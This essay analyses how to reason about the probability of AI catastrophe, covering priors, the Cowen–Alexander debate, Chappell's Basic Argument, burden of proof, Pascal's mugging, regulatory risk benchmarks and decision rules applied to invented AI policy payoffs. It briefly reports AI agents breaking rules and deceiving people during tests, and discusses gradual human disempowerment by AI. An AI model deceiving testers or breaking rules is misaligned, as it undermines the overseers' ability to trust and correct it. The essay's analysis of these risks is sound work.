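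When an argument fails, the sceptic can sensibly fall back on whatever she would have believed if she had never heard it. For the pencil, that probability is practically zero. For AI it is higher, because there is a worked-out case for danger and the median researcher in the surveys puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%. But she still has to choose a starting point. People who are very worried sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as though we should expect catastrophe until evidence shows otherwise. Others start near zero and raise the number as evidence comes in. No formula can decide between these starting points, and because the evidence is thin, much of the initial difference remains after both sides have considered it.

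Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their method may itself be mistaken. They take a report that puts a risk at one in a billion, which their method raises to about one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the weighted average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

It applies equally to confident predictions of doom. Suppose somebody has a ten-step argument that AI will kill everyone with 99% probability, and each step has an independent 5% chance of a serious error. The chance that all ten steps are sound is about 60%. If the fallback is again 5%, the total is

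0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 5% ≈ 61%.

The pessimist's estimate has fallen by 38 percentage points, while that of the sceptic with the 0.1% argument has risen by about half a point. The sceptic's estimate changed far more in proportion, but a government that had planned around 99% would have more to reconsider.

Allowing for flawed arguments doesn't show that Geoffrey Hinton was right to call an estimate of 1% very foolish. The sceptic allowed a one in ten chance that she was wrong, and for that case she used the researchers' median estimate from 2023. Her overall estimate was still only 0.6%.

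## Does not knowing the odds count for caution or against it?

Evidence this thin allows a wide range of estimates. Some people conclude that it is pointless to worry about a danger nobody can foresee, while others conclude that ignorance on this scale is a reason to worry. Two well-known bloggers debated this in 2023.

### Taking the plunge

The economist Tyler Cowen put the case against worry in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He argues that most living Americans have never experienced a truly radical change in technology, and that AI will be one. When printing began, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution or that presses would one day print the works of Hitler and Lenin. Nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, on which every specific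 future we might imagine, including extinction, is only a distant possibility. Cowen also thinks people argue themselves into fear. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything ends than one in which a civilisation holds together.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology.
2. So any particular forecast about AI, including extinction, is improbable.
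3. The calm of recent decades will end whatever we do about AI, so keeping it is not an option.
4. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, China may build it first.
5. Therefore we should "take the plunge".

Cowen opposes slowing down AI development, but not all precautions. He wants people to work on alignment and has paid for some of that work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

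Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who also writes a blog, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He boils Cowen's essay down to two lines: we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine. That is the fallacy in his title. His own argument can be set out like this:

1. If we know nothing about how a situation will turn out, we have no grounds for calling a bad outcome unlikely.
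2. To call it unlikely, we need a specific case, such as a relevant track record.
3. Cowen says that nobody knows how AI will turn out, and he makes no such case.
4. So he isn't entitled to call extinction a distant possibility.

Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and we would not conclude that it was harmless. He then looks for something that might support Cowen's second premise. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began and none of them killed everybody, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a pessimist can answer that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and that the predecessor died out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Somebody would have to argue that one of these records is the better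 guide. (The second is shakier than Alexander makes it sound, since some of those species may have evolved into their successors, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA.)

Counting the possibilities doesn't help either. The aliens may be missionaries or scientists, or they may want to buy uranium, and if we list a hundred such stories and treat them as equally likely, the one in which they kill us gets 1%. Adding more stories would lower that figure without making the Earth any safer.

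### What ignorance leaves open

Alexander is right that Cowen's second premise doesn't follow from the first. Even if every detailed scenario is improbable, many of them may end the same way. A doctor can't say what will kill a healthy man of sixty, and any specific cause, such as a fall at 74 or one kind of cancer, is unlikely. But the man will almost certainly be dead in sixty years.

Cowen also applies his agnosticism unevenly. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee that it will bring immense benefits or prolong American power, and his conclusion depends on both. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* reports that he has said he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, but someone can be unconvinced of this and still give it a 10% chance.

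However, ignorance doesn't imply danger any more than it implies safety. Alexander claims that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement (his example is "are bloxors greeblic?") should give it a 50% chance of being true. This has the same problem as the principle of indifference, because human extinction, permanent rule by machines and lasting prosperity can't each have a 50% chance of being the final outcome. Alexander doesn't use this rule for AI. He puts the chance of extinction at 33%, after what he describes as a lot of thought, and he has to justify that figure as much as Cowen has to justify "distant".

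Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. This could happen even if most of the fears were groundless. Suppose ten dangers each look 10% likely to be real, and researchers can settle only five of them. Those five will probably turn out to be groundless, and the other five, still at 10%, will then be the most worrying. This pattern is a reason to try to make the remaining dangers easier to study, but not to lower the 10%, which already allows for a nine in ten chance that each fear is groundless.

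Cowen is also right that inaction carries risks. He imagines readers asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that we are leaving the ground anyway. A country that gave up AI would still face wars and epidemics, perhaps without tools that could have helped. But the dangers of pausing and of going ahead still have to be compared, and Cowen's first premise makes that harder for him as well as for his opponents. There are also many options between stopping and going ahead at full speed, including the alignment work he funds.

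### The Basic Argument

Richard Yetter Chappell, the philosopher in the online argument about Ada Lovelace, has tried to get from uncertainty to action without telling any particular story of disaster. On 8 January 2026, Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, made these claims:

- Superintelligence is only a matter of time. Nothing rules it out in principle, we shouldn't assume that politics will prevent it, and we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
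- The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long.
- Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity could gradually lose power to it.
- We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.

He concludes that AI risk urgently warrants more research and some precautions.

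The opening claim is stronger than the argument needs. Someone who sees a 50% chance that nobody will ever build superintelligence can still see a 1% chance that it will be built in the next five years. That 1% comes from reasoning about priors and recent progress, which also allowed for values well below 1%. So 1% is a sensible estimate, but Chappell treats it as the lowest sensible estimate, which is harder to defend.

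From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against such a floor because probabilities in large systems often end up close to 0 or 1. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The essay adds that past scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence. This history is a fair reason for a low estimate, but the mathematics helps less, because we also need to know whether the probability is heading for 0 or for 1. And, as with Lovelace's engine, being 98% sure that progress will stall still leaves up to 2% for superintelligence. The essay's response to such objections is that a historical record should stand until someone produces evidence against it. But a record of only a few revolutions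 is too short to support odds of one in a million.

Chappell's claim about survival is vague. Someone who gives humanity a 60% chance of surviving superintelligence could say "We can't be confident", and so, at a stretch, could someone who gives it 99%. The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it kills us. If the chance of catastrophe after it arrives is 10%, the combined risk is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If it is 1%, the combined risk is 0.01%. A danger sceptic can accept everything Chappell says about dates and still reject the argument at this step, if she has good reasons to expect people to stay in control.

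Chappell aims the claim about gradual disempowerment at readers who doubt that AI will suddenly become much more capable, but asserts it without much argument. A slow loss of control would give people more time to notice and object, although they might not want to give up what the machines were doing for them.

The AI researcher who had argued with Chappell about dates also objected to the last step. Effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, often judge a cause by how important it is, how neglected it is and how much difference extra work would make. The researcher thought AI risk failed all three tests. AI companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously, so it isn't neglected. And since nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist, the only policy available is a blanket ban, which would be harmful and would never end.

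Neglect is a good test for a donor deciding where the next pound will do the most good, but not for a society deciding whether to have protection at all. A donor may reasonably decide that the fire brigade has enough money, but the town still needs one. The point about tractability is better, though it was stronger in January 2026 than in July, when existing AI agents broke rules and deceived people during tests, which gave researchers behaviour they can study now. It is uncertain whether what they learn will apply to a superintelligence.

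The conclusion is modest. "Precautionary measures" could mean a safety test before release or a worldwide ban, and Chappell says he is only addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. His argument succeeds against them, because even a 0.01% chance that everyone dies amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, and research costs little by comparison. But the argument can't help anyone choose between Coxon's temporary ban and Huang's reliance on product liability law.

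### Who has to prove what?

The same researcher relied on the maxim, made famous by Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and told another participant in the discussion that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) also puts the burden on people who worry about AI risk. He says they need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to address a risk that is far from certain.

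Sagan's maxim is sound as a rule about belief because, by Bayes' rule, the lower a claim's prior probability, the higher the likelihood ratio needed to make it probable. But how much evidence people worried about AI need depends on what they are claiming. Someone who starts by giving an AI catastrophe one chance in a thousand would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach an even chance, but only about 10 to reach 1%. So evidence that is much too weak to show that a catastrophe is coming may still be enough to show that there is a 1% chance of one.

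Other people put the burden of proof on whoever imposes the risk. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required drug companies to show that their products were safe before selling them. Aircraft makers and nuclear reactor operators have similar duties. The people exposed to these risks mostly haven't agreed to them and don't share the profits, so it seems unfair to make them prove the danger as well. By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic should have to show that their systems are safe.

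Either rule becomes absurd if we apply it without limit. If the worriers must prove their case before anyone acts, the proof may come only with the catastrophe. Alexander recalls that early in the covid pandemic some doctors reassured the public that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. But if inventors had to prove that no use of their invention would ever do great harm, nobody could have sold a printing press.

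The way out is to hold belief and action to different standards. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the point in 1953 by comparing a test for a lethal amount of poison in a drug with a test for faults in a batch of belt buckles. Even if the statistics are the same, we would want to be much surer about the drug before shipping it, because a mistake would be much worse.

There are two mistakes to weigh. A false alarm means taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, at a cost F. A miss means failing to take one that was needed, at a cost M. If the probability of the danger is p and the precaution works, then taking it is better on average when

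p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M).

Suppose clearing an office when the fire alarm rings costs £2,000 in lost work, and staying put in a real fire would cost £10 million in deaths and injuries. (Both figures are invented.) The staff should leave whenever the chance of a fire is above about one in 5,000. They don't have to believe that the building is on fire. In the same way, somebody can think that AI almost certainly won't kill everyone and still want companies to test it for dangerous behaviour.

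False alarms do add up, however. Staff who have to leave the building every day will start to ignore the alarm or take out its batteries. The cost of a false alarm also depends on the precaution. If the danger is unreal, a rule that companies must report accidents wastes some paperwork, whereas a worldwide halt to AI development could delay medicines for years. It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence as the measures become more drastic, and Cowen's complaint about freedom has most force against the most drastic ones. (The sum also treats p as known, and there are other rules for choosing when it isn't.)

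### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, so any nonzero chance that he exists gives belief infinite expected value. The usual objection is that the same reasoning supports belief in any number of rival gods, including one who punishes people for believing in Pascal's. Critics suspect that the case for caution about AI is a similar wager, with stakes so large that the probability no longer matters. From the New World suggests that people who argue this way should worry about theology instead. A commenter on Chappell's post noted that 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism and asked whether we should give it more than a 1% chance of being true, since its stakes are very large too.

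Yudkowsky devised a version without infinity in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, and promises to come back the next day with far more than it contains. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have magical powers and to be able to grant any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that this is true and that the mugger will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) of them, so the expected gain is

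10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days,

for the price of one. Pascal can't find a flaw in the sum and hands over his wallet.

One way to resist the mugger is to doubt his promises more as they grow. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way early in the dialogue. Pascal says he would trust a promise of 20,000 livres much less than one of 100, and the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the reward rises, no promise can tempt him. It's sensible to treat a stranger's promises this way, though it's hard to prove that credence must always fall that fast. Chappell deals with muggings in much the same way, but finds the stakes in existential risk far more credible.

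*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of enough value can be better than a modest amount for certain. Most people find this absurd. Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates the choice with a donor who has £1,500. She can buy mosquito nets, which will very probably save a life, or support a project to simulate human brains on computers, which is probably physically impossible but would create enormous value if it worked. A fanatic would fund the simulations if the possible value were large enough.

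Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. A chain of invented bets shows one of them. Most of us would choose a 99% chance of saving a million lives over the certainty of saving 1,000. We would probably then choose a 98% chance of saving a billion over that. Suppose that each further bet multiplies the lives by a thousand and cuts the chance by a hundredth of its value. After about 2,750 bets, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. To avoid accepting such a bet, we must at some point refuse a thousandfold gain because of a very slight fall in the odds. Another implication is that some ways of avoiding fanaticism make our choices depend on remote events that we can't affect. If extra happiness counts for less when the world has already contained a lot of it, then the donor needs to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt before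 she can choose a charity.

Bradley Monton reached the opposite conclusion in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He considers a game in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is £2 if heads comes on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds £1 to the expected value (½ × £2, ¼ × £4, ⅛ × £8 and so on), so the total is infinite. Anyone who maximised expected value would pay all she had to play, and would very probably end up poor. Monton thinks we should instead treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. David Thorstad's essay *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), on Reflective Altruism, gives Monton's threshold as 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion. That is just high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger. But any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a mugger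 who talked Pascal into a credence slightly above it could still take his money. Someone could also split a real danger into very many versions, each below the threshold, and ignore them all.

Philosophers haven't settled this, but they may not need to for AI. Monton's threshold is unusually low. The French mathematicians Condorcet and Borel had earlier suggested ignoring probabilities of around one in 100,000 and one in a million, respectively. A 1% risk is a thousand times higher than Condorcet's threshold, which is the highest of the three, so all three would take it seriously, and so would Wilkinson.

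The charge of Pascalian reasoning is fair for some arguments about AI and the far future. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who considers an estimate that 10⁵² happy people could live in the future. Even if that estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives. When the stakes are this large, the argument works with almost any probability. Thorstad complains that writers pick a "nontrivial" probability without giving evidence for it. He counters with a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, which would be terrible but to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

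He also warns that each use of the move makes an argument less likely to be right. An argument that depends on six separate claims, each with a 1% chance of being true given the ones before it, has a one in a trillion chance of being right. Chappell replied under the essay that people insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and that Thorstad can't treat his own priors as the default and put the burden of proof on everyone else. Both have a point, but Thorstad's doesn't much weaken the Basic Argument, which needs only a couple of uncertain claims and doesn't depend on anyone being born in the very distant future.

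### Risks that people already pay to reduce

If we count only people alive now, a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone comes to 0.008 expected deaths. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who put the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride at about one in a million, so 8,000 such rides carry the same expected number of deaths. That is reason enough for cyclists to wear helmets, but no country would set up a ministry to prevent it. A 1% chance of killing everyone comes to 80 million expected deaths. A risk that large is worth worrying about for the sake of people alive now, while the one in a trillion risk is worth worrying about only if we also count vast numbers of people who may never exist.

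Regulators already demand protection against dangers far less likely than 1%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives benchmarks for reactors in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target for airliners in advisory circular 25.1309, and the UK's Health and Safety Executive sets limits for industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Regulator | Event | Highest acceptable probability |
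|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Serious damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A particular system failure that would destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per hour of flight |
| Health and Safety Executive | One industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |

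The target for aircraft looks extreme because it covers only one kind of failure during a single hour of flight. Regulators set it by assuming that an airliner might have about a hundred such failures. The target allows them together to cause one disaster in ten million hours, so a passenger on a ten-hour flight faces a risk of up to one in a million from this source.

To compare AI with a reactor, we need a yearly risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 0.1% over the decade, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. That matches the benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, an accident that may kill nobody. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and investigators have not traced any deaths to the accident. A danger sceptic who replaced the 10% with 0.4% would get 1 in 250,000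 a year. That is within both reactor benchmarks, but neither was meant for an accident that could kill everyone.

We can also extend the British limit to larger accidents, although the Health and Safety Executive doesn't do so. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely, then one that would kill eight billion must have a probability below 1 in 800 billion a year. A one in a trillion risk would meet even that limit. The sceptic's 1 in 250,000 would be about three million times too high.

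A regulator couldn't simply copy a number from the table into a law on AI. Engineers can test pumps and valves and calculate, though not always correctly, how often a reactor will fail, whereas the probabilities for AI are opinions. Societies are also inconsistent about risk. Road accidents kill about one American in 8,000 every year, and Americans accept this because they want to drive. Even so, people who say that a 1% chance of disaster is too small to bother with are asking for much less protection than they get whenever they board a plane.

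### A tiny effect on a large risk

A critic who accepts all this could still object that, although the danger may be 1%, any single person or policy will change it by a tiny amount at most. Anyone who works on it would then still be chasing a tiny probability of a huge reward.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes this more troubling. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague, and that the brewery also makes vaccines but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the combined chance is one in a quadrillion. But the future could contain ten quadrillion people, so buying the pint would save ten lives on average. (Monton's threshold wouldn't help this Pascal, because one in a quadrillion is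 twice the threshold.) The stranger then points out that every act has some chance of affecting humanity's survival. Driving to one supermarket instead of another might lead to a crash with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal suggests that such possibilities cancel out, and the stranger replies that they will never cancel exactly.

For a government or a large foundation, the effect need not be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. On average, that would save 80,000 of the people now alive, at $12,500 each. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is a guess, but even if it is a thousand times too optimistic, the spending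 would about break even by that standard. The figure would have to be badly wrong before the spending resembled paying the mugger.

One person's share is much smaller, but that is true of most things people do together. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting. Suppose a vote has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and that the better government would be worth £100 to each of 50 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is £500, and nobody calls voters the victims of a mugging. Similarly, if 10,000 researchers could together lower the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, each would lower it by one in ten million on average. Across eight billion people, that is 800 lives each. (These inputs are invented too.)

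The comparison with voting works only if people's combined efforts do some good, so the objection about tractability also applies here. Efforts can also do harm. OpenAI, for example, was founded partly out of fear of AI but went on to speed up the race to build it.

The stranger in the pub has given Pascal no reason, apart from the size of the stakes, to think that buying the pint is more likely to save humanity than to doom it. The same goes for the choice of supermarket. A reactor inspector does have a reason to think that checking the valves helps, because faulty valves cause accidents. There is also fairly good reason to think that testing AI agents before release helps, since tests can reveal faults while people can still fix them. It is much harder to say whether one country would make the world safer by pausing while its rivals carried on.

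## How should one choose when the odds are unknown?

An expected-value calculation needs a probability, and for an AI catastrophe the probabilities are opinions. Economists and philosophers have devised several rules for choosing with no probability or only a rough range. These rules often conflict, and they raise the older question of whether it makes sense to treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

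### Thirty red balls

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. The player draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the colour she bet on. Given a choice between red and black, most people bet on red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most bet on "black or yellow". Both times they pick the bet whose odds they know, 30 in 90 and then 60 in 90.

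No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black makes sense if the player thinks there are fewer than 30 black balls, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" makes sense if she thinks there are more than 30.

Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND Corporation analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, tried such bets on some leading economists and statisticians of the day. Paul Samuelson chose consistently. Howard Raiffa didn't, and felt guilty about it. Leonard Savage had worked out the theory that a rational person always acts as if she had a probability for everything, but he too broke his own axioms, and he stuck to his choices after thinking them over.

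People who think these choices are a mistake argue that a yellow ball shouldn't affect the player's decision, because in each pair of bets it pays the same whichever bet she takes. Without the yellow balls, both decisions are between red and black. Raiffa added an argument in which a coin toss picks the player's bet. If heads gives her the bet on red and tails gives her "black or yellow", her chance of winning is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔, or 50%. If heads gives her black and tails gives her "red or yellow", her chance is also 50%, however many balls are black. Yet she prefers each half of the first package to the matching half of the second.

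Ellsberg thought that the coin changed the problem, and that it was reasonable to care how good one's information is as well as which way it points. His argument is the stronger one for AI, because the coin removes the uncertainty only when the two bets have the same prize and one wins exactly when the other loses, and no two AI policies are like that. But a dislike of unknown odds doesn't automatically favour caution, because the odds of what would follow a halt in AI development are unknown too. Some of Ellsberg's subjects preferred the unknown odds, and he considered them no less reasonable than the rest.

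### Nine made-up numbers

Suppose a minister has to choose a policy on AI for the next ten years. She can let companies go at full speed, make them slow down and add safeguards, or halt the work. The table gives the value of each result in points.

| Policy | No human-level AI this decade | It comes and is benign | It comes and is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Slower, with safeguards | −5 | 85 | −300 |
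| Halt | −10 | −10 | −10 |

All nine numbers are invented, and the bottom row assumes that a halt would work everywhere. If one policy were at least as good as another in every column and better in one, the minister could discard the worse policy. Decision theorists agree on this rule, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), and the hard part is choosing among the policies that remain, which in this table are all three.

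The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the simplest rule, now known as maximin. The minister finds each policy's worst result and chooses the one whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −1,000, −300 and −10, so she halts.

Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ignores any evidence the minister has about them. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) examines a planner who knows how well people fare under an existing policy and has incomplete evidence about a new one. As long as the new policy might turn out worse, a planner who follows maximin keeps the old one, regardless of the evidence about which is more likely to be better. Likewise, if researchers spent ten years making a dangerous outcome less and less likely, a minister who follows maximin would still halt until they had ruled it out completely.

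Savage suggested a different rule in 1951, minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy in the same column would have yielded. If AI turns out benign, for example, the best policy was full speed, which yields 100, so a minister who halted has a regret of 110.

| Policy | Regret if no human-level AI | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
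|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Slower, with safeguards | 5 | 15 | 290 | 290 |
| Halt | 10 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

The minister chooses the policy with the smallest figure in the last column, so she halts again. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they yield the same choice only in special cases. This table is one of those cases. If benign AI were worth 300 at full speed and 285 with safeguards, the largest regret would be 310 from halting and still 290 from safeguards, so she would choose safeguards. She would halt under maximin however much benign AI was worth.

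The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that when we compare policies by regret, adding one that nobody would choose can change which is best. Suppose an adviser adds a reckless crash programme worth −20 without human-level AI, 400 if that AI is benign and −5,000 if it is dangerous. The minister rejects the programme because its largest regret is 4,990. But adding it raises the largest regret of halting to 410 and that of safeguards to only 315, so she now picks safeguards instead of a halt. An industry lobbyist could therefore propose such a programme to prevent a halt.

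Analysts use minimax regret to assess real policies. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 model structures from published work on climate and the economy, derived a set of policies from them, and ranked the policies by their largest regret across many possible futures. This favoured faster cuts in emissions. A regulator of AI has no comparable stock of published models, so the largest regret would depend much more on who filled in the regret table.

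The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought it too gloomy to consider only the worst result. His rule mixes the best and worst results of each policy. If w is the weight on the worst, the scores are:

- full speed: 100(1 − w) − 1,000w = 100 − 1,100w
- safeguards: 85(1 − w) − 300w = 85 − 385w
- halt: −10

Full speed ranks first only if w is below about 2%, and halting only if w is above about 25%. Between those values, safeguards rank first. The weight w measures how pessimistic the minister is and is not a probability. Hurwicz's rule doesn't determine how pessimistic she should be.

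The principle of indifference doesn't help her either. If she gives all three columns the same probability, the averages are −300, −73 and −10, so a halt comes out best. If she splits the first column into 40 separate cases and treats all the resulting columns as equally likely, safeguards come out best. If she splits it into 138, full speed does.

### Putting some probabilities back

The minister may know enough to use probabilities after all. Suppose she is fairly confident that the chance of no human-level AI this decade is 90%. Let d be the chance that it comes and is dangerous, which leaves 0.1 − d for the benign case. The expected value of full speed is

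0.9 × 0 + (0.1 − d) × 100 − d × 1,000 = 10 − 1,100d.

It is 4 − 385d for safeguards and −10 for a halt. So full speed is best if d is below about 0.8%, safeguards if it is between about 0.8% and 3.6%, and a halt if it is higher. Since she gives human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving, these thresholds correspond to chances of about 8% and 36% that it would be dangerous if it arrived.

The published estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these thresholds. If we ignore differences in deadlines and definitions, full speed is the better choice at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a halt is better at the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. So even with the payoffs fixed, the minister can't settle the matter by consulting experts.

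In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for someone who has a range of credences and can't narrow it down. She judges each policy by its lowest expected value under any credence in the range. The rule accounts for the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to ⅔, so she judges a bet on black as if there were no black balls, while a bet on red keeps its known chance of ⅓.

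Suppose the minister still puts the chance of no human-level AI at 90%, and thinks that d lies between 0.1% and 2%. Full speed and safeguards both do worst when d is 2%. Full speed is then worth −12, safeguards −3.7 and a halt −10, so she chooses safeguards. If her range runs from 0.1% to 10%, the values at 10% are −100, −34.5 and −10, so she halts.

Both choices depended only on the highest credence she was willing to include in the range, and if she includes 10%, she is allowing for the possibility that human-level AI is certain to be dangerous if it comes. One sufficiently alarmed adviser could therefore decide the policy by getting his estimate into the range. Anyone who uses this rule needs a standard for excluding estimates, and the disagreements over AI make any such standard contentious.

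Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme. It combines a best estimate with the worst credence in the range, weighting the best estimate by how much the decision-maker trusts it. Suppose the minister's best estimate of d is 0.5%, within a range of 0.1% to 10%. At 0.5%, full speed is worth 4.5 and safeguards about 2.1. If she gives her best estimate less than about 67% of the weight, she should halt. Between 67% and about 96% she should choose safeguards, and above that she should go at full speed. Many people seem to treat AI forecasts this way, giving a forecaster's number some weight but not very much.

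The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a person can reasonably give extra weight to bad results even when she knows the odds. In the theory that Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies to carbon emissions, each person has an attitude to risk as well as probabilities and values. One cautious attitude amounts to squaring the chance of doing better. To score full speed with d at 0.5%, the minister starts from the worst result, −1,000. She has a 99.5% chance of doing at least 1,000 points better than that, and a 9.5% chance of gaining a further 100. The score is

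−1,000 + 0.995² × 1,000 + 0.095² × 100 ≈ −9.1.

Safeguards score about −7.1 and a halt −10. With the same probabilities, expected value favoured full speed. With this attitude, the minister should switch to safeguards when the danger reaches about 0.4% and to a halt when it reaches about 1%, instead of at 0.8% and 3.6%. Unlike maximin, the rule still gives good results some weight, so a large enough benefit can make up for a danger.

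Buchak adds the ethical claim that when we choose for other people without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Hardly anyone has asked the people who would bear the risks of AI, so her argument about climate seems to apply to AI too. But it's hard to say how cautious a reasonable person could be, and somebody dying of a disease that AI might help cure could resent the assumption. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this sort of caution about risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown odds.

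### What if the table is wrong?

Under either maximin or minimax regret, the minister would halt whether the dangerous result was −1,000 or −1,000,000. The expected-value thresholds are much more sensitive to this number. Many people would say that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as benign AI is good. If we multiply the two dangerous results of building AI by a hundred, to −100,000 and −30,000, safeguards beat full speed once the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 12,000, and a halt beats both above about 1 in 2,100.

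The case for safeguards depends on how well they work. If they cut the loss from 1,000 to only 900, rather than to the 300 assumed in the table, the minister who maximises expected value should never choose them. She should go at full speed when the probability of danger is below about 1.8% and halt when it is above that. People who want a middle course therefore need evidence that particular safeguards would help against the most dangerous systems, which nobody has been able to test.

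The case for a halt also depends on the halt working. If rival countries carried on at full speed, a minister who halted at home might still end up with −1,000. If they could cause that result whatever she did, all three policies would have the same worst case, and maximin would give her no reason to prefer any of them. To choose between them, she would have to ask how much each policy changed her rivals' behaviour or the chance of disaster, and that again requires thinking about probabilities.

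The table may also lack a column, because with AI the decision-maker may not be able to list every possible state of the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as the study of choice among "known unknowns", in which she can list the states even if she can't say how likely each one is. Before July 2026 few people would have listed anything like the attack on Hugging Face. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects to AI regulation based on risk management because regulators can't use it to prevent harms that nobody can foresee. This is true of specific harms, but some measures, such as cutting off a system's internet access, help against many harms at once, including a few that nobody has imagined.

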